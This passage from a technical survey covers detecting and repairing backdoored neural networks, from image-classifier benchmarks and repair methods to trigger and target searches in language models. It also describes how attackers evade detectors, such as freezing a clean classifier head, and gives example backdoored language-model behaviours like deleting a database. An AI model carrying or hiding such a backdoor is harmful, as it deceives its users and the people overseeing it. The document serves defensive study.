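where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, is 1 if the two tables are proportional. The tables have the same size even if one network has more neurons than the other, so the method can compare different architectures.

Two clean models trained on the same data should respond in broadly similar ways, so a small pattern that makes their responses differ may be activating a backdoor that only one of them has. Ordinary adversarial changes can have the same effect, so Lie Detector also checks how sensitive the model is to fine-tuning before it flags a backdoor. The paper reports a relative improvement over the best earlier detectors of 5.4% on ordinary classifiers and 11.9% on models that generate text.

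Lie Detector needs no models known to be clean, but the user must own the whole clean training set and pay two providers to each train a model on it. This may suit a company that outsources its training, but not someone who has downloaded one finished model. Because the method compares the two models, it could also fail if both providers started from the same backdoored base model, since both models would then share the backdoor.

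### The HTell benchmark

HTell's inventors ran the largest comparison with published rates for all these data-free detectors. They tested HTell on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs or TinyImageNet. The older detectors were too slow for the full collection, so they compared all the methods on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. They reset the older detectors' thresholds for each combination of dataset and architecture, using HTell's reference models and another 65 clean and 970 backdoored ones.

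Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate. The overall figures include the digit models. The noise method is the search from random noise by Wang and Zhang's team, and DQ is the simple test of average final-layer weights.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 98%, 4% | 99%, 1% | 99%, 0% | 99%, 2% |
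| BARBIE | 86%, 62% | 87%, 62% | 92%, 68% | 88%, 59% |
| DQ | 52%, 8% | 65%, 22% | 43%, 5% | 58%, 16% |
| Neural Cleanse | 53%, 18% | 54%, 13% | 61%, 16% | 47%, 15% |
| FreeEagle | 26%, 17% | 44%, 12% | 16%, 7% | 35%, 13% |
| MM-BD | 32%, 26% | 40%, 15% | 20%, 16% | 35%, 19% |
| Noise method | 20%, 5% | 7%, 9% | 1%, 2% | 7%, 9% |

The overall detection rate for Neural Cleanse seems to be a mistake. Its results on the four datasets work out to 56%, not 47%.

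A detector that raised alarms at random would have equal true and false positive rates, so the gap between them roughly measures how much better a detector does than chance. The gap is 97 percentage points for HTell, 42 for DQ, 29 for BARBIE, 23 for FreeEagle, 16 for MM-BD and −2 for the noise method. DQ only examines weights, yet it did better than all four data-free methods that rely on slow optimisation. BARBIE had a slightly easier task than the other methods because it only had to flag the model, while they had to name the target class.

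Most of these detectors did much better in their original tests. Neural Cleanse caught all six backdoored models with no false alarms, but it was built to find patches, and the new benchmark includes many other triggers. MM-BD originally flagged 11% to 13% of clean CIFAR-10 models, half the rate in the table. The noise method originally had an AUC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10. *FreeEagle* reported better results than some detectors that use clean images, but it did worse than Neural Cleanse in this comparison.

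BARBIE's false alarms are the most surprising result, because Zhang and his co-authors tested it on more than 10,000 models and reported fewer false alarms than seven other detectors. The HTell researchers suggest that their results differ because their clean models were more varied, having been trained from scratch with different random seeds.

The small number of reference models may be another reason. The benchmark has 20 combinations of dataset and architecture but only 150 clean models for setting the older detectors' thresholds, which is seven or eight per combination. If a detector takes the lowest and highest values among seven clean models as its normal range, an eighth clean model has a 2/8, or 25%, chance of falling outside it. With three independent indicators, the chance of falling outside at least one range is 58%. BARBIE widens its ranges to reduce this problem, but it also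 uses many indicators.

HTell's inventors chose the attacks and architectures, which may have favoured their method. The paper lists universal, all-to-all and clean-label attacks, but no backdoors limited to one source class, which FreeEagle and BARBIE were partly designed to catch. Inventors' comparisons also tend to favour the newest method. FreeEagle beat the noise method in its own paper, BARBIE then beat FreeEagle, and HTell has now beaten all three.

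### Pre-trained models

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), by Quan Zhao, Linkang Du and colleagues, is a larger study of data-free detectors. It tests them on pre-trained models, which have learned general features from a large dataset and which people often download and adapt to their own tasks. The study uses more than 30,000 models and covers the common backdoor attacks. It found that existing data-free methods fail on most pre-trained models and give users a false sense of security.

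Zhao and colleagues improved the existing methods, but serious weaknesses remained. They traced the cause of these weaknesses using convergence speed, which is how quickly an optimisation settles on an answer. They call this a side-channel signal, meaning information that comes from how a process runs rather than from its result. They also used it to build a new data-free detector that outperformed the existing ones, but they still consider the problem unsolved.

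Zhao and colleagues' study probably does not cover HTell, because the HTell paper appeared only three months before they presented the study at the USENIX Security conference. The evidence for HTell on pre-trained models is limited. In the experiment with house numbers and traffic signs, the attacker planted the backdoor in an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, and the user trained a new classifier on top. HTell caught 119 of 120 backdoored classifiers and flagged none of 60 clean ones. But CIFAR-10 is tiny compared with the datasets behind most pre-trained models, and the researchers could set the thresholds using other classifiers from the same experiment.

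### How many alarms are real

Suppose HTell's 99% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate hold everywhere, and a site uses it to check 100,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors. HTell would catch 99 of the backdoored models and wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 99 of the 2,097 flagged models, or 4.7%, would have a backdoor.

The table repeats this calculation for other proportions of backdoored models.

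| Models with a backdoor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 1,800 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

In HTell's full benchmark, 92% of the models had backdoors, so nearly every alarm was real. At a site where attacks are rare, nearly every alarm would be false. For example, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and BARBIE performed as it did in the benchmark, about one alarm in 670 would be real.

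The 2% false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from nine false alarms on 426 clean models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 4.0%, so the share of alarms that are real could range from about 8% down to 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test the detector on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

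A second test can remove some of the false alarms. If the site ran MM-BD on the 2,097 flagged models, and the two detectors' errors were independent, about 35 backdoored and 388 clean models would remain flagged. The share of real alarms would rise only to 8%, and the site would dismiss almost two-thirds of the backdoored models that HTell had found. A useful second test would need much lower error rates than MM-BD had in this benchmark.

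A site can rank its models by HTell's statistic and investigate the highest first, instead of using a fixed threshold. HTell's inventors tried this on mixed collections in which no model was known to be clean. In their hardest case, with ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models among 100 clean ones, the average precision was between 91% and 100%, depending on the architecture. Average precision is 100% when every backdoored model ranks above every clean one. If only one model in 1,000 were backdoored, many more clean models could rank above it.

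In this example, a pass is more informative than an alarm. HTell misses one backdoored model and passes 97,902 clean ones, so a model that passes has about a 1 in 98,000 chance of being backdoored. That figure depends on attackers using methods that HTell can detect. If every attacker froze the head and HTell caught only 11% of the backdoors, a model that passed would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being backdoored, barely lower than before the test.

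### What a test can do without knowing the attack

An attacker who knows the test can often avoid it, and basic statistics shows why no detector can be safe against every attack. A detector divides all possible models into those it flags, a set A, and those it passes. Let P(A) be the probability that honest training produces a model in A, and Q(A) the probability that a particular attack does. These are the false and true positive rates, and for any detector

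Q(A) − P(A) ≤ D

where D is the total variation distance between P and Q, meaning the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of models. If D is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 2% can catch at most 12% of the backdoored models, whatever it measures and however many reference models it has.

A defender who knows the attack can flag the models that it is much more likely to produce than honest training is. Without that knowledge, the defender has to choose which models to flag before the attacker acts. If the false positive rate is 2%, 98% of honestly trained models go unflagged, and the attacker can try to make a backdoored model that resembles those. To catch every possible attack, the defender would have to flag every model an attacker could produce, including many that honest developers also produce.

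Freezing the head is the extreme case of this for detectors that examine only the head. The attacker uses a head from a clean model, so P and Q are identical in everything the detector examines, and D is zero. HTell's detection rates against this attack, 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs, are indeed not far above its false positive rates of 3% and 2%. The limit depends on which part of the model the detector examines, which is why probing one block earlier restored most of the detection.

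Even access to the whole model may not always be enough to tell whether someone planted a behaviour or the network learned it by accident. *FreeEagle* includes a backdoor that makes a classifier label sheep in a green meadow as wolves. An honest developer whose wolf photographs all happened to show green meadows might end up with a very similar model, and inspecting the weights would not show how the behaviour arose.

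An attacker needs a model that looks clean, is accurate on ordinary images and responds reliably to the trigger. When attackers trained the head to keep the target class's weights and bias close to those of the other classes, clean accuracy fell by more than one percentage point and the attack success rate by more than two. HTell still detected 54% of these models on CIFAR-10 and 39% on traffic signs. Freezing the head hid the backdoor better and lowered accuracy less, so the need to keep a model accurate does not always help the defender much.

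*Pick your Poison* (2023) argues that attackers need a backdoor that is both hard to detect and hard to remove, but have to trade one against the other. If a backdoor escapes detection but is fragile, a defender can remove it by repairing the model as a precaution, with little loss of accuracy.

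## Repairing a model with little or no clean data

A defender who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution doesn't need a detector but still needs clean images, usually far more than a detector would. The detector L-RED caught 56 of 60 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 clean images in total. Experimenters usually allow 2,500 for repairs on the same dataset.

### Why a repair needs more images

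A detector doesn't change the model, so its images only have to reveal one shortcut. A repair changes the weights, which can affect ordinary inputs as well as those with a trigger, so the clean images have to cover everything the network should keep doing. For example, a network repaired with one photograph of each traffic sign can learn to classify all of those photographs correctly and still get worse at recognising signs at night or from the side.

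In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by repairing three backdoored models, first with 20 clean images per class and then with only one per class. (This is Si Chen, not the Huili Chen of DeepInspect.) Each entry gives the accuracy on clean images, then the attack success rate.

| Model | 20 images per class | One image per class |
|---|---|---|
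| Traffic signs | 98%, 1% | 93%, 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82%, 3% | 52%, 18% |
| Faces | 86%, 3% | 44%, 35% |

With one image per class, the repair left the traffic-sign backdoor fully working and ruined the other two models without quite removing their backdoors.

The defender also has to hold back some images to check the result. If a model is 92% accurate, an accuracy measurement on 100 images has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so a loss of two points could easily go unnoticed. With 2,500 images, the standard error is about half a point.

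### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean images with their correct labels. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain in *Fine-Pruning* why this may leave the backdoor in place. Some neurons in a backdoored network respond to the trigger but output zero on clean images. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. The gradient for a weight leaving one of these neurons is the neuron's output multiplied by an error term, so it is zero on clean images. The gradients for the weights entering the neuron are also zero, because the usual activation function is flat below zero. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore leaves these weights unchanged.

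Fine-pruning removes silent neurons before fine-tuning:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. A channel is a group of neurons that look for the same feature at different positions.
2. Remove the channels one by one, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen level.
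4. Fine-tune what is left to recover the lost accuracy.

The table gives the attack success rates for three backdoored models. For the traffic-sign model, any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, so the rate was harder to reduce.

| Model | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |

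Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points and raised it on the traffic signs.

An attacker can defeat pruning alone by making the backdoor use the same neurons as clean inputs. When Liu and his co-authors built such an attack, pruning lowered the speech model's accuracy by 55 points before it weakened the backdoor enough. Fine-tuning can still change these neurons because clean inputs activate them. Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate on that model from 78% to 0%.

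### Unlearning a trigger

If a detector has already estimated the trigger, the defender can add it to clean images, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the model on them. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested this with Neural Cleanse on 14 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, using 5% of the training data and adding the estimated trigger to half of the images in each batch. Neural Cleanse flagged all 14 models and identified the correct target class in each. The repair reduced the average attack success rate to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

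The same repair does more damage to a model without a backdoor. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged four of 14 clean models, and repairing them lowered their accuracy by 2.8 to 3.7 points. This is probably because a clean model has no small trigger to find, so the search returns a large, diffuse pattern that the network has to change a great deal to ignore.

I-BAU, the method in the comparison of 20 images with one, combines the search and the repair. It looks for weights θ that solve

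min over θ of max over δ of (1/n) Σ L(f(x + δ), y)

where L is the training loss, y is the correct label of the image x, and the sum runs over the n clean images. The inner search finds one perturbation δ that causes as many errors as possible, and the outer step trains the network to classify the images correctly despite it. With few images, a small perturbation can change all their classes without using the backdoor, just as in trigger estimation, so the network may unlearn the wrong pattern.

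### Masking neurons and weights

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) also looks for backdoor neurons, but it doesn't depend on their being silent. It gives each channel a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales the channel's response, and minimises

α·L(m) + (1 − α)·max L(m, δ)

L(m) is the loss on clean images with the masks applied. L(m, δ) is the loss after a limited change δ to the channels' scales and offsets, and the defender searches for the most harmful δ. Slightly disturbing a backdoor channel can make the network predict the target class even without a trigger, and lowering the channel's mask prevents this. The defender then removes all channels whose masks fall below a threshold.

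The 2021 paper that introduced ANP reported that 1% of the training data was enough. The pruning threshold is a weak point, though. When Xu and colleagues used 5% of the data and pruned as much as they could without losing more than two points of accuracy, ANP removed only three of 14 backdoors. Pruning a fixed 20% of the channels removed five of eight, but it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and destroyed two of the models.

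One-shot adversarial weight masking, which Chai and Chen introduced in 2022, is meant for a defender with as few as one clean image per class. It first searches for a pattern that makes the network err on the available images, then masks individual weights to weaken those that respond to it. Masking single weights damages the network less than deleting whole channels, which matters when there are too few images to repair the damage by fine-tuning.

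### Where the 5% budget comes from

The usual clean-data budget of 5% of the training set is a convention that probably spread from early repair papers, such as the 2021 paper on neural attention distillation (NAD), which reported results with 5%. NAD fine-tunes one copy of the model and then trains another to attend to the same parts of each picture as the first. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, call 5% typical. Using the same budget makes methods easier to compare, but the figure isn't based on a survey of how much clean data defenders have.

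*TARE* varied only the share of clean data, using ten CIFAR-10 models with a small patch as the trigger. Fine-pruning removed 30% of the channels in all the larger convolutional layers. The paper counted a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate fell to 5% or less. At some shares of clean data, one run did not finish.

| Clean data | Images | Fine-pruning: points lost | Backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: points lost | Backdoors removed |
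|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3.8 | 9 of 10 | 0.6 | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 3.1 | 10 of 10 | 0.9 | 1 of 10 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.3 | 9 of 9 | 1.2 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.6 | 9 of 9 | 1.0 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 0.7 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.0 | 9 of 9 | −0.4 | 10 of 10 |

With fine-pruning, more clean data improved accuracy but hardly affected backdoor removal, probably because a few hundred images are enough to rank channels by activity, while restoring the network after pruning takes many more. Fine-tuning has no pruning step, so how well it removed the backdoor depended on the amount of clean data.

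The sweep changed the amount of training as well as the number of images. Every run made ten passes over the clean data, so a run with 50,000 images made 100 times as many updates as a run with 500. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects the result. With 5% of the data, fine-tuning removed one of 14 backdoors at a learning rate of 0.02 and all 14 at 0.05, but the higher rate lowered accuracy by about four points.

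These results also come from a trigger whose backdoor is easy to remove. On BackdoorBench models with four other kinds of trigger, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD together removed the backdoor in only one of 69 runs. A low attack success rate after repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone, because the test covers only the triggers someone tried, and further training may bring the behaviour back.

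### What a repair costs a clean model

The same researchers ran each repair on matching models without a backdoor. With 1% clean data, fine-pruning lowered these models' accuracy by 3.8 points, the same drop as in the backdoored models. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from pruning and retraining rather than the backdoor.

This matters for precautionary repairs. If a model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected cost is

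(1 − p) × cost for a clean model + p × cost for a backdoored model

If a site fine-pruned all its models with 5% clean data, and accuracy fell as much as it did on CIFAR-10, each clean model would lose about two percentage points of accuracy. When one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, 999 clean models would take that loss for each backdoored model repaired.

A repair can also raise accuracy if the original developer stopped training too early. BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate when it trains models for three attacks, including WaNet, which bends images. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of practically clean models trained this way by an average of 1.8 points. After the researchers corrected the learning-rate schedule, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Reese and his co-authors' view that repair always lowers accuracy is therefore right for well-trained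 models but not for all models.

### Smaller budgets for object detectors

Object detectors are harder to repair because they make many predictions for each picture, and a trigger may make an object disappear instead of changing its class. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) adapts the min-max approach to this task. The method picks an object in a clean picture and searches for a small change within its box that makes the detector either misclassify or miss it, favouring whichever is easier. It then trains the detector to find the object despite the change.

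With about 5% of the training data, this repair left a median attack success rate of 16.3% on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and 3.7% on MTSD, a set of street scenes with traffic signs. The best older method in the comparison left 94.5% and 65.3%. The repaired VOC detectors correctly found only about two-thirds of the objects that carried a trigger, so preventing the attack did not always restore the right answer. The repair also reduced the detectors' performance on clean pictures by up to a tenth of its original level.

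| Clean data | VOC: images, attack success | MTSD: images, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500, 16.3% | 100, 3.7% |
| 1.25% | 125, 26.9% | 25, 10.8% |

Here, using fewer clean pictures weakened removal, and the attack success rate on MTSD nearly tripled. The method removes the backdoor by training on altered pictures, so it has no equivalent of the pruning step that worked with a few hundred images on CIFAR-10. It still did far better with 25 pictures than the older methods did with 100.

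### Pruning from the weights alone

A defender with no images can't measure which channels are silent. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) instead looks for channels that are unusually sensitive to their input. The Lipschitz constant of channel k is the smallest number C_k for which

‖F_k(x) − F_k(x′)‖ ≤ C_k·‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs, where F_k is the channel's output. It limits how much the output can change when the input changes by a given amount. The method estimates it from numbers stored in the network:

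score_k = ‖W_k‖₂ · |γ_k|/σ_k

W_k is the matrix of the channel's weights, and ‖W_k‖₂ is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The other two numbers come from batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. σ_k is the channel's usual spread, and γ_k is its scale, learned in training.

The rule removes every channel whose score is more than u standard deviations above the average for its layer. If a layer's scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and u is 3, it removes any channel that scores above 1.6. A larger u removes fewer channels. The defender still has to choose u, and cannot check how that choice affects accuracy without images.

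The rule relies on the trigger being small. If a trigger of norm 0.6 has to change a channel's output by 6, the channel's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10. For a trigger of norm 6, the constant only has to be at least 1, which may be ordinary. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the method worked well against faint triggers but failed against several that change the image more.

### Generating substitute images

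Chen and her co-authors' method, FRED, creates images for the repair by model inversion. DeepInspect had already done this in a simple form, by adjusting pixels until the model gave the desired class a high probability.

Fine-tuning on pictures made by plain inversion could strengthen a backdoor. In a model with a yellow-square backdoor, the easiest way to get a confident "speed limit" answer may be to draw a yellow square. If the defender then fine-tunes on that picture with the label "speed limit", the training reinforces the link it was meant to break. Chen and her co-authors raise this risk but did not report seeing it. In their tests, plain inversion mostly produced pictures that looked like noise and were poor training material.

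FRED searches the images that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce. The GAN is trained on clean images from another dataset and turns a list of numbers into an image. For each class, FRED adjusts the numbers so that the image looks realistic and the backdoored model assigns it to that class. An earlier inversion method, GMI, does the same. However, even when the researchers used a better generator whose images looked almost perfect, the attack success rate after repair was more than ten times as high as with real images.

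They traced this to two kinds of instability and added a penalty for each:

- A small perturbation could change the model's answers on many generated pictures at once. I-BAU then unlearned that perturbation instead of the trigger. FRED repeatedly looks for the most harmful shared perturbation and adjusts the pictures until the model's output stays nearly the same with it.
- The model had not converged on the generated pictures as it had on its training images, so fine-tuning on them changed the weights too much and lowered accuracy. FRED favours pictures for which the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is small.

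Repairing one traffic-sign model with GMI's pictures left it with 86.5% accuracy and a 10.1% attack success rate. With both penalties, accuracy was 94.5% and the attack success rate was 5.9%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the second penalty.

The next table covers eight backdoors in traffic-sign models. Each entry gives accuracy, then attack success rate. The first three methods supplied I-BAU with 20 images per class.

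| Trigger | Real images | Plain inversion | FRED | Channel-Lipschitz pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, few pixels | 98%, 3% | 88%, 8% | 95%, 2% | 94%, 2% |
| Faint, whole image | 98%, 6% | 95%, 6% | 94%, 1% | 94%, 1% |
| Smooth pattern | 98%, 10% | 82%, 5% | 97%, 2% | 18%, 2% |
| WaNet | 94%, 5% | 17%, 97% | 94%, 5% | 1%, 99% |
| Different for each input | 97%, 2% | 45%, 11% | 91%, 10% | 92%, 10% |
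| Square | 96%, 1% | 45%, 16% | 94%, 6% | 81%, 23% |
| Watermark | 96%, 1% | 62%, 9% | 87%, 9% | 87%, 12% |
| Blended | 96%, 8% | 68%, 55% | 92%, 22% | 75%, 85% |

On average, FRED gave 93% accuracy and a 7% attack success rate, compared with 97% and about 5% for real images. Channel-Lipschitz pruning averaged 68% accuracy and a 29% attack success rate. Its 2% attack success rate on the smooth pattern doesn't show a successful repair, because the model's accuracy was only 18%. All eight backdoors were universal, so the results don't show how FRED would handle a source-specific one.

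FRED can also supplement a very small clean set. With one real image per class and 20 generated ones, it repaired the three models that a single real image had failed to repair. The repaired models had accuracies of 98%, 85% and 86%, and attack success rates of at most 1%.

Chen and her co-authors trained a classifier to recognise triggers, and it found none in 100 generated pictures per class. They argue that a GAN trained on clean images cannot generate the trigger. This is plausible for an artificial pattern but less so for an everyday object. For example, Liu and his co-authors used sunglasses as the trigger in their face-recognition model, and a GAN trained on photographs of celebrities could well generate sunglasses.

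The defender must also find a generator. For German traffic signs, the researchers trained theirs on another collection of traffic signs. Someone with an unusual medical classifier may not have a similar collection to train on.

### When the clean set is not clean

A defender who takes "clean" images from the same source as the training data may pick up poisoned ones. If the attacker poisoned 5% of a dataset and the defender draws 2,500 images from it at random, about 125 will carry the trigger and the wrong label. Fine-tuning on these images teaches the model the backdoor again. *Meta-Sift* (2023) reports that five defences performed much worse when less than 1% of their clean set was poisoned.

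Meta-Sift is a method for selecting a clean subset from a poisoned dataset. A model trained only on clean images will usually do badly on poisoned ones, because their labels don't match what it has learned. The method therefore looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. It gives each image a weight, and alternates between training the model on the heavily weighted images and adjusting the weights. The defender keeps the images with the highest weights, which should be the most likely to be clean.

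Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences, and only Meta-Sift worked on the full ImageNet task with 1,000 classes. It kept accuracy between about 66% and 80% and the attack success rate at 1% or less. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, however, it stopped the backdoor only by reducing accuracy to single digits. The poisoned images in a clean-label attack have correct labels, so they are harder to separate by looking for a mismatch between image and label.

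Xu, Yang and colleagues use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to help select images. They set aside the 20% of images whose labels CLIP rates least likely, which should include mislabelled ones. They also set aside the 20% that the suspect model learns most easily, since a trigger makes even a correctly labelled image easy to learn. About 70% of the data remains.

For standard patch and blended triggers, using this subset instead of a guaranteed clean 5% lowered the attack success rate after fine-pruning from 22% to 18%, but raised it after I-BAU from 17% to 26%. The selected subset was about 14 times as large as the clean one, so the comparison doesn't show that selected images are as good as clean ones.

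A clean set can also be unrealistically helpful. In an early version of the *TARE* experiments, the code used the same random draw to choose the attacker's images and the defender's. The defender therefore fine-tuned on exactly the images that the attacker had poisoned, with their correct labels restored. A real defender would not know which images to choose. After the researchers made the two draws independent, the number of successful repairs fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. For fine-pruning of the last convolutional layer alone, it fell from 18 of 32 to none.

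## Language models, where the target is not one of a short list of classes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A backdoored model might answer questions normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase, and then praise a particular politician or send a command that deletes a database. The searches for image classifiers begin with a suspected target class, but a language model's target can be any sequence of tokens, so there is no list of classes to go through. As with images, the defender usually doesn't have the training data.

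Some language models work as classifiers, for instance by labelling reviews "positive" or "negative". These models have a short list of possible targets, so only the trigger is hard to find.

### How many phrases there are to try

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible one-token triggers, 2.5 billion two-token triggers, and

50,000³ = 125,000,000,000,000

three-token triggers. A defender who tried each of these 125 trillion phrases on 20 clean prompts, at a million prompts per second, would need 79 years. Some newer models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, which makes the number of three-token phrases 27 times as large.

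If the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target, they have to search for both. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token target sentence in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, sequences of that length.

Searches on images avoid this kind of counting because they can change each pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. This doesn't work directly for tokens, because the gradient shows how to change a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, and the changed embedding usually belongs to no token in the vocabulary. Shen and his co-authors searched for trigger and target together in a poisoned model with seven billion parameters, using four methods that convert between gradients and tokens. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of about 4.5, while the attacker's own trigger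 and target gave 0.1.

One way to avoid the problem is to search for an embedding without converting it into words. *Assimilation Matters* (Zhongqi Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text encoders, such as the one in CLIP, which turn a caption into numbers. The method needs the model's weights but no knowledge of its training data, the trigger or the target. A scan takes about five minutes on an RTX 4090 GPU. In tests on 3,600 models, the method's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, was 90%. The method detects a backdoor but doesn't identify the phrase that activates it, and it doesn't cover models that write text.

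### Building a trigger one token at a time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, search for the actual phrase in a text classifier. They come from the same research group as the pairwise detector for images. For a suspected target class t, they give each candidate phrase z the score

M(z) = average of [p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z)]

where x is a clean text from another class s, and p is the probability that the model gives to a class once z has been added to the text. A low score means that the phrase makes the model confidently choose t.

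This score alone would mostly find ordinary words. "Magnificent" pushes a film review towards "positive" in any sensible model, with or without a backdoor. The defender could write a list of words to exclude, but a complete list would need every word of praise the model knows, including foreign ones. Li and colleagues use clean examples of the target class instead:

K(z) = average of cos(φ(x), φ(z)), over clean texts x of class t

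Here φ is the model's response in one of its inner layers, and cos is the cosine similarity. The response to "magnificent" should resemble the response to a positive review, which makes K high, while the response to an innocuous trigger should not. The search minimises M(z) + λK(z), with λ set to 40, so it penalises words like "magnificent" without anyone having to decide which words count as praise.

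It then builds the phrase in stages:

1. Score every single token and keep the best 20.
2. Add every token in the vocabulary to each of the 20, in every order, and keep the best 20 pairs.
3. Do the same again to get phrases of three tokens.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the staged search scores at most 4.8 million phrases for each target class, compared with 27 trillion for a full search. Testing each phrase on 50 clean reviews would still take 240 million runs of the model, which is practical only for a small model. The search also assumes that part of the trigger has some effect by itself. If the tokens only worked together, the first stage would probably discard them all.

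Li and colleagues tested ten copies of FLAN-T5-small that classified film reviews. Five had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The defender had 50 clean reviews per class, taken from a different collection than the training data. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. The full phrase ranked first or second in the two models for which the paper lists three-token results. The detection statistics also separated the true target in the five backdoored models from the 15 other combinations of model and class. But Li and colleagues did not fix a threshold in advance, and all five backdoors used the same phrase.

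The method still needed a word list as well as the clean reviews. For each class, it first excluded about 3,000 tokens that the original model, before fine-tuning, already associated strongly with that class. The defender did not have to write this list by hand, but needed the original model to produce it.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that making the list from the suspect model would not work. The backdoored model gave its trigger, "seriously", at least a 98% probability of being positive, so a cut-off on that probability would have removed the trigger. Without a list or a penalty, "seriously" ranked 830th, far behind words such as "Effective".

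The 2026 version uses a different penalty. It measures how adding a phrase moves the model's response to a negative review, and compares the direction of that movement with the direction towards real positive reviews. The average cosine similarity was 0.327 for "Effective" and 0.100 for "seriously". With λ = 50, the scores are:

- "Effective": 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6
- "seriously": 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8

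Lower is better, so "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. This method needs the model's internal responses and a small clean set for each class, but no reference models. It still works only if the model chooses from a fixed list of one-token answers.

### BAIT: looking for the target instead of the trigger

BAIT relies on how language models learn to predict each token from the prompt and the answer so far, rather than searching for the trigger. A model that has seen the attacker's target sentence many times learns both the trigger and how the sentence continues once it has begun.

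The opening words of the target sentence can be nearly as good a cue for the rest of it as the trigger. Suppose 1% of the training answers are the target sentence, and 1 in 10,000 of the other answers begins with the same words. Then 99% of the answers that begin that way are the target. If 1 in 50 of the other answers begins that way, only 34% are, so a target with a common opening is harder to find.

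The defender therefore has to guess only the first token:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and make that token the start of the answer to every prompt.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If the average is spread over many tokens (an entropy of at least 1.0), give up on this start. If it is concentrated on one (at most 0.5), add that token to the answer. In between, try the five likeliest tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
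4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, and average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and raise an alarm if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

An ordinary opening leads to different continuations for different prompts, while the opening of the target leads to the same sentence each time.

Twenty prompts are barely enough to estimate the averages. In one backdoored model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". The true probability of "have" after "We" was 0.68, but estimates from different sets of 20 prompts ranged from 0.16 to 0.77, and the estimates stabilised only at about 300 prompts. With one set of 20, "are" looked more likely than "have", so a search that always took the most likely token missed the backdoor. Looking one token ahead solved this, because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with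 a probability of 0.99. The extra computation in step 3 makes up for a shortage of clean text.

The number of starting tokens equals the size of the vocabulary, so the scan takes longer for models with larger vocabularies.

| Model | Vocabulary | Average scan |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 s |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 s |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 s |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 s |

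Models with 27 to 70 billion parameters took between 53 and 95 minutes.

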